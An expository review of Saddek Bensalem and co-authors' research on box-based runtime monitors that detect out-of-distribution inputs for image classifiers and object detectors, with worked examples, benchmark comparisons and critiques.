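# Saddek Bensalem's Work on Out-of-Distribution Detection for Neural Network Perception

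## Unfamiliar inputs and how a box monitor catches them

Out-of-distribution (OoD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that differ from a neural network's training data. For example, a network that classifies traffic signs learns from labelled photographs of a fixed list of signs. New photographs of those signs are in-distribution (ID) inputs. A shop sign, or a road sign missing from the list, is an OoD input, and any label the network gives it is wrong. To guard against such errors, a runtime monitor runs alongside the trained network and accepts or rejects each prediction. Since 2021, the computer scientist Saddek Bensalem and his co-authors have designed runtime monitors, first for image classifiers and later for the object detectors that self-driving cars use to find vehicles and pedestrians.

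Bensalem's background is in formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets its specification. According to his university page, *Saddek Bensalem*, he was a professor at Université Grenoble Alpes when he began a project on trustworthy learning-enabled systems in October 2020. Changshun Wu co-wrote every paper in the series, and dblp's *Saddek Bensalem* page shows their order. The first was Wu, Falcone and Bensalem (2021), *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes*, a preprint that reached a conference in 2023. A paper with Chih-Hong Cheng and Emmanouil Seferis followed in 2022. Two papers on object detectors came out in 2024, *BAM*, by Wu, He and colleagues (2024), and a study of the YOLO family. The 2025 conference paper, *Mitigating Hallucinations in YOLO-based Object Detection Models*, by He, Wu and colleagues, gives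 Bensalem's affiliation as CSX-AI. The team expanded it into a journal article, *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Real-time Object Detection*, by Wu, He and colleagues (2026).

### Why the check happens at runtime

The last layer of a classifier produces one number per known class, and the prediction is the class with the largest number, so every input is assigned to a known class. A network trained only on digits therefore labels a picture of a shoe, or random noise, as a digit, however accurate it is on familiar images. Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, point out that this holds "by definition", because a plain classifier cannot output "do not know".

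Wu and colleagues give several reasons why it is usually not possible to prove before deployment that the network behaves well. Verification compares a system with a specification, and a learned component generally has none. Nobody has written down which arrangements of pixels make a pedestrian; there are only examples. The inputs are also long vectors with an immense number of possible values, and the proof methods available in 2021 did not scale to the networks that industry uses. Abnormal behaviour is also often discovered only in operation. Wu and colleagues therefore replace the missing specification with a record of the training data, and compare each new input with that record while the system runs.

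A runtime check cannot compare a prediction with the correct answer, because that answer isn't available while the car is moving. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023) lists the indirect evidence a check can use instead: a second sensor, physical knowledge such as Newton's laws, consistency from one moment to the next, and the network's own internal activity. Bensalem's monitors use internal activity. They can report that an input looks unfamiliar, but that does not necessarily mean the prediction is wrong.

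### Confidence and distance

The cheapest measure of familiarity is the network's own confidence. The softmax function turns the raw class scores z₁, …, z_C into positive numbers that add up to 1:

softmax(z)ᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_C))

A monitor can reject any prediction whose largest softmax value falls below a cut-off, say 0.9, but networks often give high values to inputs unlike any in their training data. Cheng and colleagues trained classifiers on handwritten digits and then gave them 10,000 pictures of clothing. The classifiers assigned about 4,000 of the pictures to a digit with a probability between 0.95 and 1.

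The formula partly explains this. Softmax depends only on the differences between the scores. Raw scores of 6, 1 and 1 give the winning class 0.987, and so do scores of 1, −4 and −4, although the evidence for the winner is much weaker in the second case. A high value means that one known class scores well above the others, which can happen even when the input resembles none of them. Ordinary training also doesn't teach a network to lower its confidence on novel inputs. Adjustments can help. In the same digit experiment, dividing the raw scores by 3 before applying softmax made it possible to filter out much of the clothing without losing much on the digits.

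A monitor can catch every OoD input by rejecting everything, so methods are usually compared by FPR95, the share of OoD inputs a monitor accepts when it is set to accept 95% of ID inputs. A lower FPR95 is better. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a test contains 200 familiar objects and 100 unfamiliar ones. The tester adjusts the cut-off until the monitor accepts 190 of the familiar objects. If it also accepts 30 of the unfamiliar ones, its FPR95 is 30%. This figure doesn't depend on how common unfamiliar objects are. If there were 1,000 of them and the monitor accepted 300, it would still be 30%, though far more of the accepted predictions would be wrong.

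FPR stands for "false positive rate", and here a "positive" is an input that the monitor accepts as familiar. Henzinger and colleagues, as well as Wu, Falcone and Bensalem, use "positive" for an input that the monitor rejects. The terms "missed unknown" (an OoD input that the monitor accepts) and "false alarm" (an ID input that it rejects) avoid this ambiguity.

On the standard tests, an input's distance from the training data is a better guide to whether it is unfamiliar than the network's confidence. Each input produces a feature vector, which lists the neuron values at one chosen layer. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) store the feature vectors of the whole training set, scaled to length 1. Their method, KNN (k nearest neighbours), computes the distance from a new input's feature vector to the k-th nearest stored vector and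 rejects the input if that distance is too large. The cut-off is set using only ID data, so nobody has to guess what unfamiliar inputs will look like.

They tested this on a classifier for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with k = 50 and five sets of unfamiliar images. The average FPR95 was 57.67% for softmax confidence and 29.15% for KNN. This is a large improvement, but KNN's results varied widely, from 18.50% on the easiest set to 47.84% on a set of photographs of places. The comparison did not include box monitors, so it doesn't show where they would rank.

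KNN has to keep its reference data, which comes to 25.6 million numbers for 50,000 training images with 512 values per vector. Fast search libraries can handle this, and Sun and colleagues note that approximate search takes milliseconds even over billions of images. A box monitor avoids the search by discarding the individual vectors and keeping only the outline of the region they occupy.

### From on/off patterns to boxes

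A predecessor of the box monitor, described in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2018; conference version 2019), recorded even less about each neuron. It stored only whether each neuron in a layer was on (above zero) or off, so every correctly classified training image produced a string of bits. At runtime, the monitor raises a warning if a new image's string differs from every stored string for the predicted class in more than γ places.

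A monitor for the stop sign, tested on German traffic signs, was too strict at γ = 0. It flagged 32.92% of validation images, and only about a tenth of those were the network's mistakes. With γ = 3 it flagged 4.58%, and 54.54% of those were mistakes. All of these images came from familiar categories, so the experiment measured how well the monitor finds misclassifications and gives little evidence about how it handles unknown objects.

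The method's weak point was storing the words. Cheng and colleagues used a binary decision diagram, a graph that encodes a Boolean formula. They put its practical limit at around 200 neurons, and in the traffic-sign experiment they monitored only a quarter of the neurons in an 84-neuron layer. When Henzinger and colleagues tried the method on a layer of 84 neurons, they ran out of memory on a machine with 8 GB. Wu and colleagues cite this failure as a reason to prefer boxes, but it reflects a limitation of the decision diagram more than of on/off patterns as such. The 2023 tutorial by Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan describes later monitors that keep the words in plain arrays and search them in parallel on a graphics processor.

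Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, whose paper appeared at a conference in 2020, introduced the box monitor with clustering on which Bensalem's group builds. (The idea is still in circulation: *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) cites their paper.) They keep the range of each neuron's values instead of an on/off bit. For a set of feature vectors with n values each, the box is

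[a₁, b₁] × [a₂, b₂] × … × [aₙ, bₙ]

where aᵢ is the smallest value that any vector in the set has in dimension i, and bᵢ is the largest. To build the monitor, one runs the training images through the network, sorts the vectors of the correctly classified images by class, and computes boxes for each class. At runtime the network first predicts a class. The monitor then accepts the prediction if the new feature vector lies inside one of the boxes for that class, and otherwise rejects it.

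Wu and colleagues illustrate the box with five vectors of two values each: (0.2, 0.8), (0.1, 1.0), (0.1, 0.5), (1.0, 0.3) and (0.6, 0.2). The first values run from 0.1 to 1.0 and the second from 0.2 to 1.0, so the box is [0.1, 1.0] × [0.2, 1.0]. The box would also accept (0.9, 0.9), a vector not in their example, because both values are within range. This vector lies in a large corner of the box that contains none of the five. Its nearest neighbour among them, (1.0, 0.3), is about 0.61 away, whereas each of the five has a neighbour within 0.42.

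Clustering removes much of that empty space. The first three points lie on the left of the square and the last two at the lower right. The two groups have separate boxes, [0.1, 0.2] × [0.5, 1.0] and [0.6, 1.0] × [0.2, 0.3]. The vector (0.9, 0.9) falls outside the first box because 0.9 is above 0.2, and outside the second because 0.9 is above 0.3, so the monitor rejects it. The enclosed area drops from 0.72 to 0.09.

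However, the small boxes can also raise false alarms. Another new vector, (0.15, 0.45), lies only 0.07 from the training point (0.1, 0.5), and the large box accepts it. Both small boxes reject it because 0.45 falls just outside their range for the second coordinate, which is a mistake if the input is familiar.

### What a box costs and what it guarantees

A box over n neurons takes 2n numbers to store, regardless of the number of training images, so a layer of 84 neurons needs 168 numbers. Checking a vector means comparing each value with its two bounds, so the work grows linearly with n. If a class has several boxes, storage and checking work also grow with the number of boxes. Most of the computation happens before deployment. For handwritten digits, with several layers monitored on a laptop, Henzinger and colleagues report 158.8 seconds for clustering the training vectors, 7.6 seconds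 for creating the boxes and 2.1 seconds for checking all 10,000 test images.

A box monitor never rejects an input that was used to build it. Henzinger and colleagues add that if the boxes have "converged", meaning that no further input from a known class would enlarge them, then any input the monitor rejects does not belong to the predicted class. It is hard to see how anyone could confirm convergence from a finite data set. The researchers imitated it by adding the test images of the known classes to the boxes, which was certain to remove the false alarms because those images were now part of the monitor. Their traffic-sign data, with fewer than 1,000 training images per class, fell well short of convergence, and they had to use coarser clusters and enlarge every box by 10%.

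A box monitor's acceptance does not guarantee that an input is familiar, because an unknown object may happen to produce values inside a box. Boxes are prone to this error because they limit each neuron separately. If two neurons always rise and fall together, their training values form a narrow diagonal band, and the box around that band includes two corners that contain no training vectors. Henzinger and colleagues tried a tighter shape, the octagon, which also limits each pair of neurons. Its storage and checking time grow with the square of the number of neurons. In their digit test, boxes on four layers caught more unknowns than octagons on one layer, raised fewer false alarms, and took 2 seconds instead of 121. The comparison is uneven because the boxes covered more layers, but it suggests that adding layers improves precision with less computation than using a more complex shape.

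Henzinger's group and Bensalem's both choose the number of boxes using k-means, an algorithm that divides vectors into k groups around k centres. They raise k one step at a time and stop when the next step would reduce the total squared distance to the centres by less than a fraction τ, the clustering threshold. A smaller τ gives more, tighter boxes. Henzinger and colleagues set τ to 0.07 for three of their data sets and 0.3 for the traffic signs, using the same value for all classes and layers in each case. Wu and colleagues object that nobody had studied how this choice affects the monitor. They tune τ separately for each class and layer. They also draw boxes around misclassified training inputs, which allows a third verdict, "uncertainty", where the two kinds of box overlap.

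## Monitors for image classifiers: adjusting the boxes

### Boxes for right and wrong predictions

Wu and colleagues build a separate monitor for every class at every monitored layer. They split the training images that the network assigns to the class into correctly and incorrectly classified ones, then cluster each group's feature vectors separately and draw a box around each cluster. The monitor for the digit 3, for instance, has "correct" boxes made from real 3s and "incorrect" boxes made from other digits that the network misclassified as 3s.

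At runtime, the monitor accepts a feature vector that lies only in a correct box for the predicted class. If the vector lies in both correct and incorrect boxes, the monitor returns "uncertainty". It rejects all other vectors.

The paper illustrates this with a small network that has two classes and two neurons in the monitored layer. The network assigns six training inputs to class 1, four of them rightly. The four correct vectors form two clusters, with the boxes [0.078, 0.222] × [0.062, 0.162] and [0.69, 0.79] × [0.61, 0.71]. The two wrong ones share the box [0.289, 0.389] × [0.281, 0.381]. A new input with the vector (0.14, 0.13) falls inside the first correct box, so the monitor accepts it. Another, with (0.58, 0.56), falls inside no box, so the monitor rejects it. (The paper seems to take the boxes from one layer and the two new vectors from the layer before it, but the verdicts come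 out the same if one layer is used throughout.)

The incorrect boxes can only turn some acceptances into "uncertainty". A vector such as (0.35, 0.35), which lies only in the incorrect box, would be rejected even without that box, because no correct box contains it.

Wu and colleagues also use that verdict as a diagnosis. Many uncertain inputs mean either that the boxes are too coarse or that the network mixes its right and wrong predictions at that layer. Shrinking the boxes should distinguish the two problems, since it should fix only the first. But Wu and colleagues concede that boxes shrunk to one training vector each will almost never overlap, however mixed the network's features are. A fall to zero uncertainty is therefore weak evidence of a good monitor.

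### Measuring the empty space

Wu and colleagues compare values of the clustering threshold τ by measuring how much of the original single box the small boxes still occupy. They cut each side of the single box into as many equal intervals as there are training vectors, which gives a grid of cells. The "resolution" in the paper's title refers to this grid. Their measure, clustering coverage, is the share of cells that the small boxes touch.

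In the five-point example, the single box is [0.1, 1.0] × [0.2, 1.0]. Dividing each side into five intervals gives 25 cells, each 0.18 wide and 0.16 high. The small box [0.1, 0.2] × [0.5, 1.0] touches 4 cells, in the top four rows of the first column. The small box [0.6, 1.0] × [0.2, 0.3] touches 3, in the last three columns of the bottom row. The coverage is therefore (4 + 3)/25 = 0.28. The small boxes fill only 12.5% of the single box by area, but coverage is higher because a cell counts in full even when a box overlaps only part of it.

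With ten neurons and thousands of training vectors, the grid has far too many cells to list. The number of cells a box touches is instead the product of the number of intervals it touches on each side. The preprint's formula for that number has its two terms in the wrong order, and it gives −2 for the tall side of the first small box. Swapping them isn't quite enough, because the formula then counts one interval too many wherever a small box starts at the lower edge of the single box. For m training vectors, a side [a, b] of the single box and a side [a′, b′] of the small one, this version agrees with the direct count:

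⌈m(b′ − a)/(b − a)⌉ − ⌊m(a′ − a)/(b − a)⌋

The first term rounds up and the second rounds down. For the tall side it gives 5 − 1 = 4.

When boxes overlap, adding up their cells counts the shared ones more than once. An exact count would be slow, so Wu and colleagues compute an upper and a lower estimate. The upper estimate is the plain sum, and the lower one subtracts the cells in every overlap between two boxes. If three boxes share a cell, the upper estimate counts it three times and the lower one counts it zero times (three boxes minus three pairs). On handwritten digits, the two estimates differed by less than 0.1%. The exact count can still fall below the lower estimate, because two boxes can touch the same cell without overlapping, and both estimates then count that cell twice. This should matter little on a fine grid.

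Coverage then narrows the choice of τ. At τ = 1 each group of vectors gets a single box, and as τ approaches 0 the clusters shrink towards single vectors. Coverage hardly changes near either end, so the useful values lie in between, and a binary search finds the limits of this middle range. To find the upper limit, the search starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and computes the coverage at 0.5. If that is clearly lower than the coverage at 1, the upper limit must lie above 0.5, and the search continues between 0.5 and 1. Otherwise it continues between 0 and 0.5. The halving repeats until the interval is short enough, and a mirror-image search finds the lower limit. Someone still has to choose a value within the range, and coverage can't determine it, because it measures empty space but not which unknown inputs will land there.

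### Digits against clothing

The main test used a classifier that correctly labels 99.24% of the test digits in MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. The unknown inputs came from Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing. Wu and colleagues took 10,000 images from each collection, monitored the last four layers, and tried 12 values of τ from 1 down to 0.01. With ten classes, this gave 480 monitors. The monitors took about 41 minutes to build and 85 seconds to test on a PC with 8 GB of memory.

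The paper's curves show that monitors at the output layer raised few false alarms, but with large boxes they missed a great many clothing pictures. Smaller boxes caught far more of them. In most cases the monitors kept accepting the familiar digits until τ fell below about 0.1, so the boxes could be tightened while adding few false alarms. Changing τ made no difference for four of the ten classes.

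The output layer was the best layer to monitor on MNIST. On Fashion-MNIST, the fourth-to-last layer usually did better than the three after it. Wu and colleagues also tested the monitors on CIFAR-10 photographs, and concluded that no general rule yet predicts the best layer. On all three data sets, the monitors gave many uncertain verdicts until they made the clusters small enough.

They justify tuning τ separately for each class by the F1 score, which combines the share of rejections that were justified with the share of unknowns that the monitor rejected. Separate values of τ always reached a higher F1 than one value for all classes. This is unsurprising, because using the same value for every class is one of the possible combinations, so the best combination can't score lower on the data used to pick it. The paper describes no separate set of unknowns for tuning, so the same clothing pictures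 seem to have been used both to choose τ and to score the result. A deployed monitor would meet unknowns that it hadn't been tuned for, and most of them would probably look more like the training data than a shoe looks like a digit.

### Corners that no training image reaches

Most corners of a box are empty, however well τ is chosen. In *Prioritizing Corners in OoD Detectors via Symbolic String Manipulation*, Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2022) aimed to find the empty corners and make the network less confident there. Bensalem is one of the paper's four authors.

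They define a corner as the part of a box where every neuron's value lies within a small margin δ of its lowest or highest bound. A box over n neurons has 2ⁿ corners. The 40 neurons they monitored on MNIST give about a trillion corners, of which the 60,000 training images can occupy at most 60,000. Nearly every corner is therefore "unsupported", meaning that it contains no training image, though the monitor would accept an input that landed there. The difficulty is deciding which unsupported corners to examine first.

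Their method turns each feature vector into a string of bits. With three bits per neuron, 000 means the value is at the lower edge of the box, 001 means it is in the lower half of the space between the edges, 011 means it is in the upper half, and 111 means it is at the upper edge. Each step up changes one bit, so the number of differing bits (the Hamming distance) roughly measures how far apart two vectors are. For two neurons, the four corners of the box are 000000, 000111, 111000 and 111111.

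Suppose training vectors occupy the first and last of these. The method drops the empty corner 111000 because a training vector has the string 011000, which differs by only one bit. It keeps the corner 000111 for testing because the nearest training string, 011111, is two bits away. A binary decision diagram, the same structure that ran out of memory in the on/off monitors, stores all the strings compactly. The program subtracts the training strings from the set of all corners, then enlarges the training set one flipped bit at a time and subtracts again, so it never has to list a trillion corners. If the monitor has several boxes, the method also discards any corner that lies well inside another box.

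Cheng and colleagues took 1,000 unsupported corners and drew 10 random points from each. On MNIST, the network's later layers gave many of these points a high softmax value, although the points were more than three bits from any training string. Three bits is a modest distance because a string for 40 neurons has at least 80 bits.

They then retrained only the layers after the monitored one, using the original feature vectors with their usual labels and the corner points labelled with a probability of 1/10 for each of the ten digits. Because the earlier layers were frozen, the feature vectors didn't change and the existing boxes remained valid. After retraining, the network gave the corner points softmax values of about 1/10. Accuracy went from 99.34% to 99.24% on the training images and from 98.8% to 98.84% on the test images.

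The repair barely reduces accuracy, but its benefit is harder to judge. The paper reports the improvement on the sampled points, without separate results for corners left out of the retraining or for real unfamiliar images. It is unclear how often a real image's feature vector would fall in such a corner. Cheng and colleagues tried to produce images that do this by adjusting training images until their feature vectors approached a chosen corner and the prediction became wrong. In one case, the network classified an altered "1" as a "4", and the image's vector fell in the corner. With a small δ, though, the search often struggled to reach the corner. They note that only formal verification could show that no image can reach it.

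### Should a monitor look for unfamiliar inputs at all?

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that a safety monitor should aim to reject wrong predictions rather than unfamiliar inputs, because unfamiliarity is only a proxy for error. A network may correctly label a photograph that is much brighter than anything in its training data, and a monitor that rejects the photograph discards a good prediction. A network may also mislabel an ordinary image, and a perfect OoD detector would miss that error. It is also unclear how unfamiliar an input must be to count as OoD. When they doubled the brightness of CIFAR-10 images, accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, but the definition of OoD doesn't settle whether those images qualify.

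To see how much this matters, they used the true labels to simulate a perfect OoD detector, which rejected every OoD image and accepted every familiar one. They tested it with two network designs on 27 OoD data sets, which covered new categories, images that had been brightened, blurred or pixelated, and images altered to fool the network. New categories are the most favourable case for the detector, because every prediction on them is wrong, but even there it caught a median of less than 93% of errors. It did worse on the other two types.

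The size of the gap depends on how accurate the network is and how common unknowns are. The MNIST classifier above gets about 76 of its 10,000 test digits wrong. If 10,000 clothing pictures were added, a perfect OoD detector would catch over 99% of all errors. With only 100 clothing pictures it would catch 57%, because the 76 misread digits would be a large share of the errors. A test with equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar images therefore overstates the share of errors an OoD monitor will catch if unfamiliar objects are rare in use.

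The incorrect boxes answer only part of this objection. They record what happens inside the network when it makes mistakes, but the MNIST classifier mislabels only about 144 of its 60,000 training images, or some 14 per class, which is very little to build boxes from. The evaluation also can't show whether these boxes help. Wu and colleagues count a misclassified digit as a miss if the monitor accepts it, but there are only 76 misclassified digits against 10,000 clothing pictures, so the scores almost entirely measure the detection of clothing.

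Guérin and colleagues tested how well a simple box monitor, without clustering, caught errors. When they built the boxes from all training images, it caught 75% of errors on average. Leaving out the misclassified images raised this to 77%, and precision was 68% in both cases. This supports keeping misclassified images out of the correct boxes, as Henzinger's group had already done and Bensalem's group also does. The experiments did not test the separate incorrect boxes. The box monitor caught more errors than the five other methods, but it did not lead when the task was to detect OoD images.

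### From yes or no to a graded score

A yes/no test treats an input just outside a box the same as one far outside it. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, published in March 2026 by a French team that cites Wu and colleagues, keeps the boxes but replaces the yes/no result with a score. One version of its method, BBAS, counts how many of an input's values fall outside the box, and the other adds up how far outside they fall. In both versions, the score for a class is the lowest score among its boxes.

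In the five-point example, the small boxes reject both (0.15, 0.45), which is very close to a training point, and (0.9, 0.9), which is not. Each vector has one value outside its nearest box, so the count is 1 for both. The distances are 0.05 and 0.6, so a cut-off between them would accept the first vector and reject the second. A score also lets the user choose how many familiar inputs to accept. Bensalem's group later made this possible for object detectors by enlarging the boxes.

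BBAS differs from the earlier monitors in other ways too. It covers convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters across the whole image. For each filter, it records the lowest and highest response and how often the filter is active. It clusters the images using only how often the filters are active, then draws the boxes using all three measurements. An "aggregated" version computes a score for every class and averages the scores, weighted by the network's softmax values, which helps when several classes have similar softmax values.

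The team tested BBAS on OpenOOD, a standard benchmark that separates "far" unknowns from "near" ones. For a network trained on photographs of objects, far unknowns include textures and digits, and near ones include photographs of other kinds of object. The table gives the FPR95 in per cent (lower is better) for the aggregated distance score, softmax confidence and KNN, the nearest-neighbour method of Sun and colleagues.

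| Training data | Unknowns | Softmax | KNN | BBAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | far | 31.72 | 24.27 | 18.02 |
| CIFAR-100 | far | 58.70 | 53.65 | 43.45 |
| ImageNet-200 | far | 35.43 | 27.27 | 21.97 |
| ImageNet-1K | far | 51.45 | 34.13 | 22.68 |
| CIFAR-10 | near | 48.17 | 34.01 | 34.03 |
| CIFAR-100 | near | 54.80 | 61.22 | 57.26 |
| ImageNet-200 | near | 54.82 | 60.18 | 57.46 |
| ImageNet-1K | near | 65.68 | 70.87 | 68.03 |

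On far unknowns BBAS clearly beats both, though on ImageNet-1K a method called SCALE, which rescales the network's internal activations, does better still, with an FPR95 of 16.53%. On three of the four data sets, plain softmax confidence has a lower FPR95 than BBAS for near unknowns, and every method in the table accepts more than half of them. But BBAS has a higher AUROC (the probability that a random unknown scores as more anomalous than a random familiar image) than softmax on both ImageNet sets, and nearly the same AUROC on CIFAR-100.

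The experiments also bear on choices Wu and colleagues had to make. K-means gave worse results than a clustering method that limits the distance between the two farthest members of each cluster. Adding earlier layers raised the AUROC for far unknowns on CIFAR-100 from 83.48% to as much as 90.01%, but lowered it for near ones, so the best layers depend on the kind of unknown as well as the data set. The team did not use OpenOOD's validation data to tune its settings, which avoids the main doubt about the choice of τ on MNIST. The comparison does not include the original yes/no monitor, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the graded score and how much from the extra layers and better clusters.

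## BAM: box monitors for object detectors

A classifier's monitor produces one result per image. That is too coarse for driving, where one camera frame may show ten cars, a cyclist and a loose horse, and only the horse is unfamiliar. In *BAM* (Box Abstraction-based Monitors), Wu and colleagues therefore adapted the box monitor to object detectors, so that it checks each object separately.

### What an object detector outputs

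An object detector turns an image into a list of detections, each with a class, a confidence value and a rectangle that marks where the object is. The rectangle is usually called a "bounding box", but it is unrelated to a monitor's boxes, which enclose feature vectors rather than parts of an image.

A detector may miss an unknown object or report it as one of the known classes. A monitor can reject the false report, but it cannot detect an object that the detector missed.

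BAM works with *Faster R-CNN*, a two-stage object detector introduced by Ren, He and colleagues (2015). In the first stage, a small network slides over a map of image features. At each position, it scores how likely each of nine reference rectangles (three sizes in three shapes) is to contain an object and adjusts the rectangle's coordinates. The second stage takes the highest-scoring rectangles, about 300 per image, and uses the pooled features inside each one to assign a class and refine the coordinates again.

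One-stage detectors skip the proposals. *You Only Look Once* (Redmon, Divvala and colleagues, 2015) introduced the original YOLO, which was designed for speed. It divides the image into a 7 × 7 grid, and the cell that contains an object's centre is responsible for detecting that object. Each cell predicts two rectangles and one set of class probabilities, so a single pass yields 98 candidate rectangles. YOLO processed 45 images per second, whereas Faster R-CNN with a large network processed 5.

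A box monitor is easier to apply to Faster R-CNN than to the original YOLO. Faster R-CNN computes a separate feature vector for every region, and the monitor can use it just as it would use a classifier's feature vector for a whole image. The original YOLO doesn't compute a separate vector for each region, so the designer of a monitor must first decide which of the network's activations belong to which object.

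### How BAM works

BAM leaves the trained detector unchanged. To build the monitor, Wu and colleagues run the detector on its training images and record a feature vector of 1,024 values for each detection. They group the vectors by class and divide each class into clusters. A class with m vectors gets

k = ⌊m/ρ⌋

clusters, where ρ is roughly the number of vectors per cluster and the brackets mean rounding down. With ρ = 50, for example, a class with 10,000 vectors gets 200 clusters. This is simpler than the earlier search over the clustering threshold τ, though someone still has to choose ρ. Each cluster then gets its own box.

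Boxes this tight would reject many familiar objects, so BAM enlarges them until they accept 95% of ID detections. The distance from a feature vector v to a box B with sides [aᵢ, bᵢ] is

d(v, B) = Σᵢ max(aᵢ − vᵢ, 0, vᵢ − bᵢ)

Each term is zero if the value lies within its range, and otherwise it is the distance to the nearest end of the range. For example, the vector (0.3, 0.4) lies outside the box [0.1, 0.2] × [0.5, 1.0] from the five-point example. Its first value is 0.1 too high and its second is 0.1 too low, so the distance is 0.2. The other small box, [0.6, 1.0] × [0.2, 0.3], is 0.4 away. The monitor would therefore reject this vector at any tolerance below 0.2.

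At runtime, BAM rejects a detection if its feature vector lies outside every enlarged box for the predicted class.

### VOS and the shape of a class

Wu and colleagues compare BAM mainly with *VOS* (Virtual Outlier Synthesis; Du, Wang and colleagues, 2022), which retrains the detector. VOS generates artificial feature vectors to teach the detector about unknown objects without collecting pictures of them. During training, it fits a Gaussian (a bell-shaped distribution) to the recent feature vectors of each class. Every class has its own mean, but all classes share one covariance matrix, which sets the width and tilt of the bell. VOS then draws 10,000 random vectors from each Gaussian and keeps the least likely one as a "virtual outlier".

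For the last third of training, an extra loss term teaches the detector to separate real objects from these outliers by their energy:

E = −log Σₖ wₖ exp(fₖ)

Here fₖ is the raw score for class k and wₖ is a learned weight. Unlike softmax, energy depends on the size of the scores as well as their differences. With all weights equal to 1, the scores (6, 1, 1) and (1, −4, −4), which give identical softmax probabilities, have energies of −6.01 and −1.01. At runtime, a small network converts the energy into a probability that the object is familiar.

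A single Gaussian describes a class poorly if the class's vectors form several groups. A union of boxes can follow separated or curved groups, because each box covers only its own part of the class. In the five-point example, the mean is (0.4, 0.56), so a Gaussian treats that vector as the most typical. But it lies in the gap between the two groups, about 0.31 from the nearest training point, and both small boxes reject it. Enlarging the boxes loses some of this advantage. The vector is 0.2 from the first box, so a tolerance of 0.2 would accept it.

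The contrast is also less direct than it looks, because VOS uses its Gaussians only to create outliers for training. At runtime, it decides based on the energy, whose boundary need not follow the outline of a Gaussian.

### Results on driving data

Wu and colleagues trained detectors on two collections of driving images, BDD100K and KITTI. BDD100K has about 70,000 training images and ten classes, including pedestrians, cars, traffic lights and traffic signs. The unfamiliar objects came from COCO, OpenImages and PASCAL VOC, which are general photo collections. Combining the two training collections, the three sources of unfamiliar objects and three backbones (the part of the network that extracts image features) gave 18 comparisons with VOS.

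Such collections need careful filtering before they can be used as OoD data. Six of VOC's 20 categories, including cars, buses and bicycles, also appear in BDD100K. Du and colleagues checked the images of their COCO and OpenImages test sets by hand, but He and colleagues later found in-distribution objects in the standard OoD sets.

BAM had the lower FPR95 in 16 of the 18 comparisons. In one of its best results, it accepted 8.52% of unknown objects, while VOS accepted 21.26%. In one of its two losses, it accepted 47.7% against 46.77%, a small difference, but almost half of the unknown objects still went undetected.

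The abstract of the conference version claims a reduction "of over 10% in most cases". This holds in 14 cases if the 10% is relative to the VOS figure, and in seven if it means percentage points. VOS also did worse on BDD100K in these tests than in its original publication, where Du and colleagues report an FPR95 of 44.27% on COCO and 35.54% on OpenImages with one backbone, and 36.61% and 27.24% with another. BAM's lead would be smaller against those figures.

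BAM's clearest practical advantage is that it doesn't require retraining the detector. Its runtime overhead depends on the number of boxes. Wu and colleagues put the overhead at 1.65%, but it was lower on KITTI, where the time per image rose from 40.8 to 41.1 milliseconds, or 0.7%. On BDD100K, with 7,000 boxes, it rose from 85.4 to 94.4 milliseconds, or 10.5%. Those boxes also hold about 14.3 million numbers, more than half as many as KNN stored for 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, so at this size the monitor loses much of the compactness that made boxes attractive.

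### Do unknown objects land outside the boxes?

BAM relies on the observation that the features of unknown objects tend to fall outside the boxes. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that nothing in ordinary training ensures this. A network trained to tell cars from trucks learns features that separate the two. Training doesn't require it to learn the features that would set a dog apart from both, so on the features it did learn, a dog may resemble a truck. A monitor that measures distance in feature space detects unusual features, but the user wants to know whether the object belongs to a known class.

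They demonstrate the problem with a classifier trained on photographs of aeroplanes, cats and trucks. When they showed it dogs, the dogs' features largely overlapped with the cats'. A distance-based detector reached an AUROC of 0.537, where 0.5 is chance. They also trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, which no real monitor could do because it has no examples of the unknowns. Even this "oracle" could not fully separate the two groups on difficult data, and some error remained for a very large model trained on internet-scale data. They call this error irreducible, which is slightly too strong because a curved boundary might separate features that a flat one can't, though a monitor would have to find that boundary without seeing any unknowns.

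Irrelevant features cause further errors. Li and colleagues found that only some directions in feature space help to identify a given kind of unknown, and that these directions vary by kind. Restricting the distance to the best directions raised the AUROC by more than 10 points on average, but choosing them required the OoD data. BAM's distance can also be distorted by irrelevant features, because it adds up the overshoot in all 1,024 dimensions with equal weight.

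BAM's results partly counter this argument. Where the rate was 8.52%, more than nine in ten unknown objects fell outside the enlarged boxes, so the premise can hold well in practice. Where it was 47.7%, nearly half fell inside, as one would expect if many features overlap. Li and colleagues tested classifiers rather than detectors, and a detector also learns to separate objects from background, which may give it richer features. The argument therefore seems right about guarantees but too pessimistic about what a monitor can achieve on a particular test set.

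One remedy, training the network with an extra class for "anything else", can miss unknown objects that don't resemble the examples of that class. Li and colleagues tried it on a classifier for keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The classifier then recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines than to cups. They name driving as a setting where the unknowns differ each time, so no fixed set of examples can represent them. Du and colleagues also tried an extra class, using their virtual outliers as examples. On BDD100K, the extra class raised the FPR95 on COCO from 44.27% to 52.98%.

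### The move to YOLO

Faster R-CNN is slow for a moving car, and not every detector provides the per-object vectors that it does. In 2024, He, Wu and Bensalem studied monitors for the YOLO family and found that the filters did much worse there than on Faster R-CNN. The group's 2025 paper likewise describes the performance of YOLO detectors and their filters on existing OoD benchmarks as often unsatisfactory.

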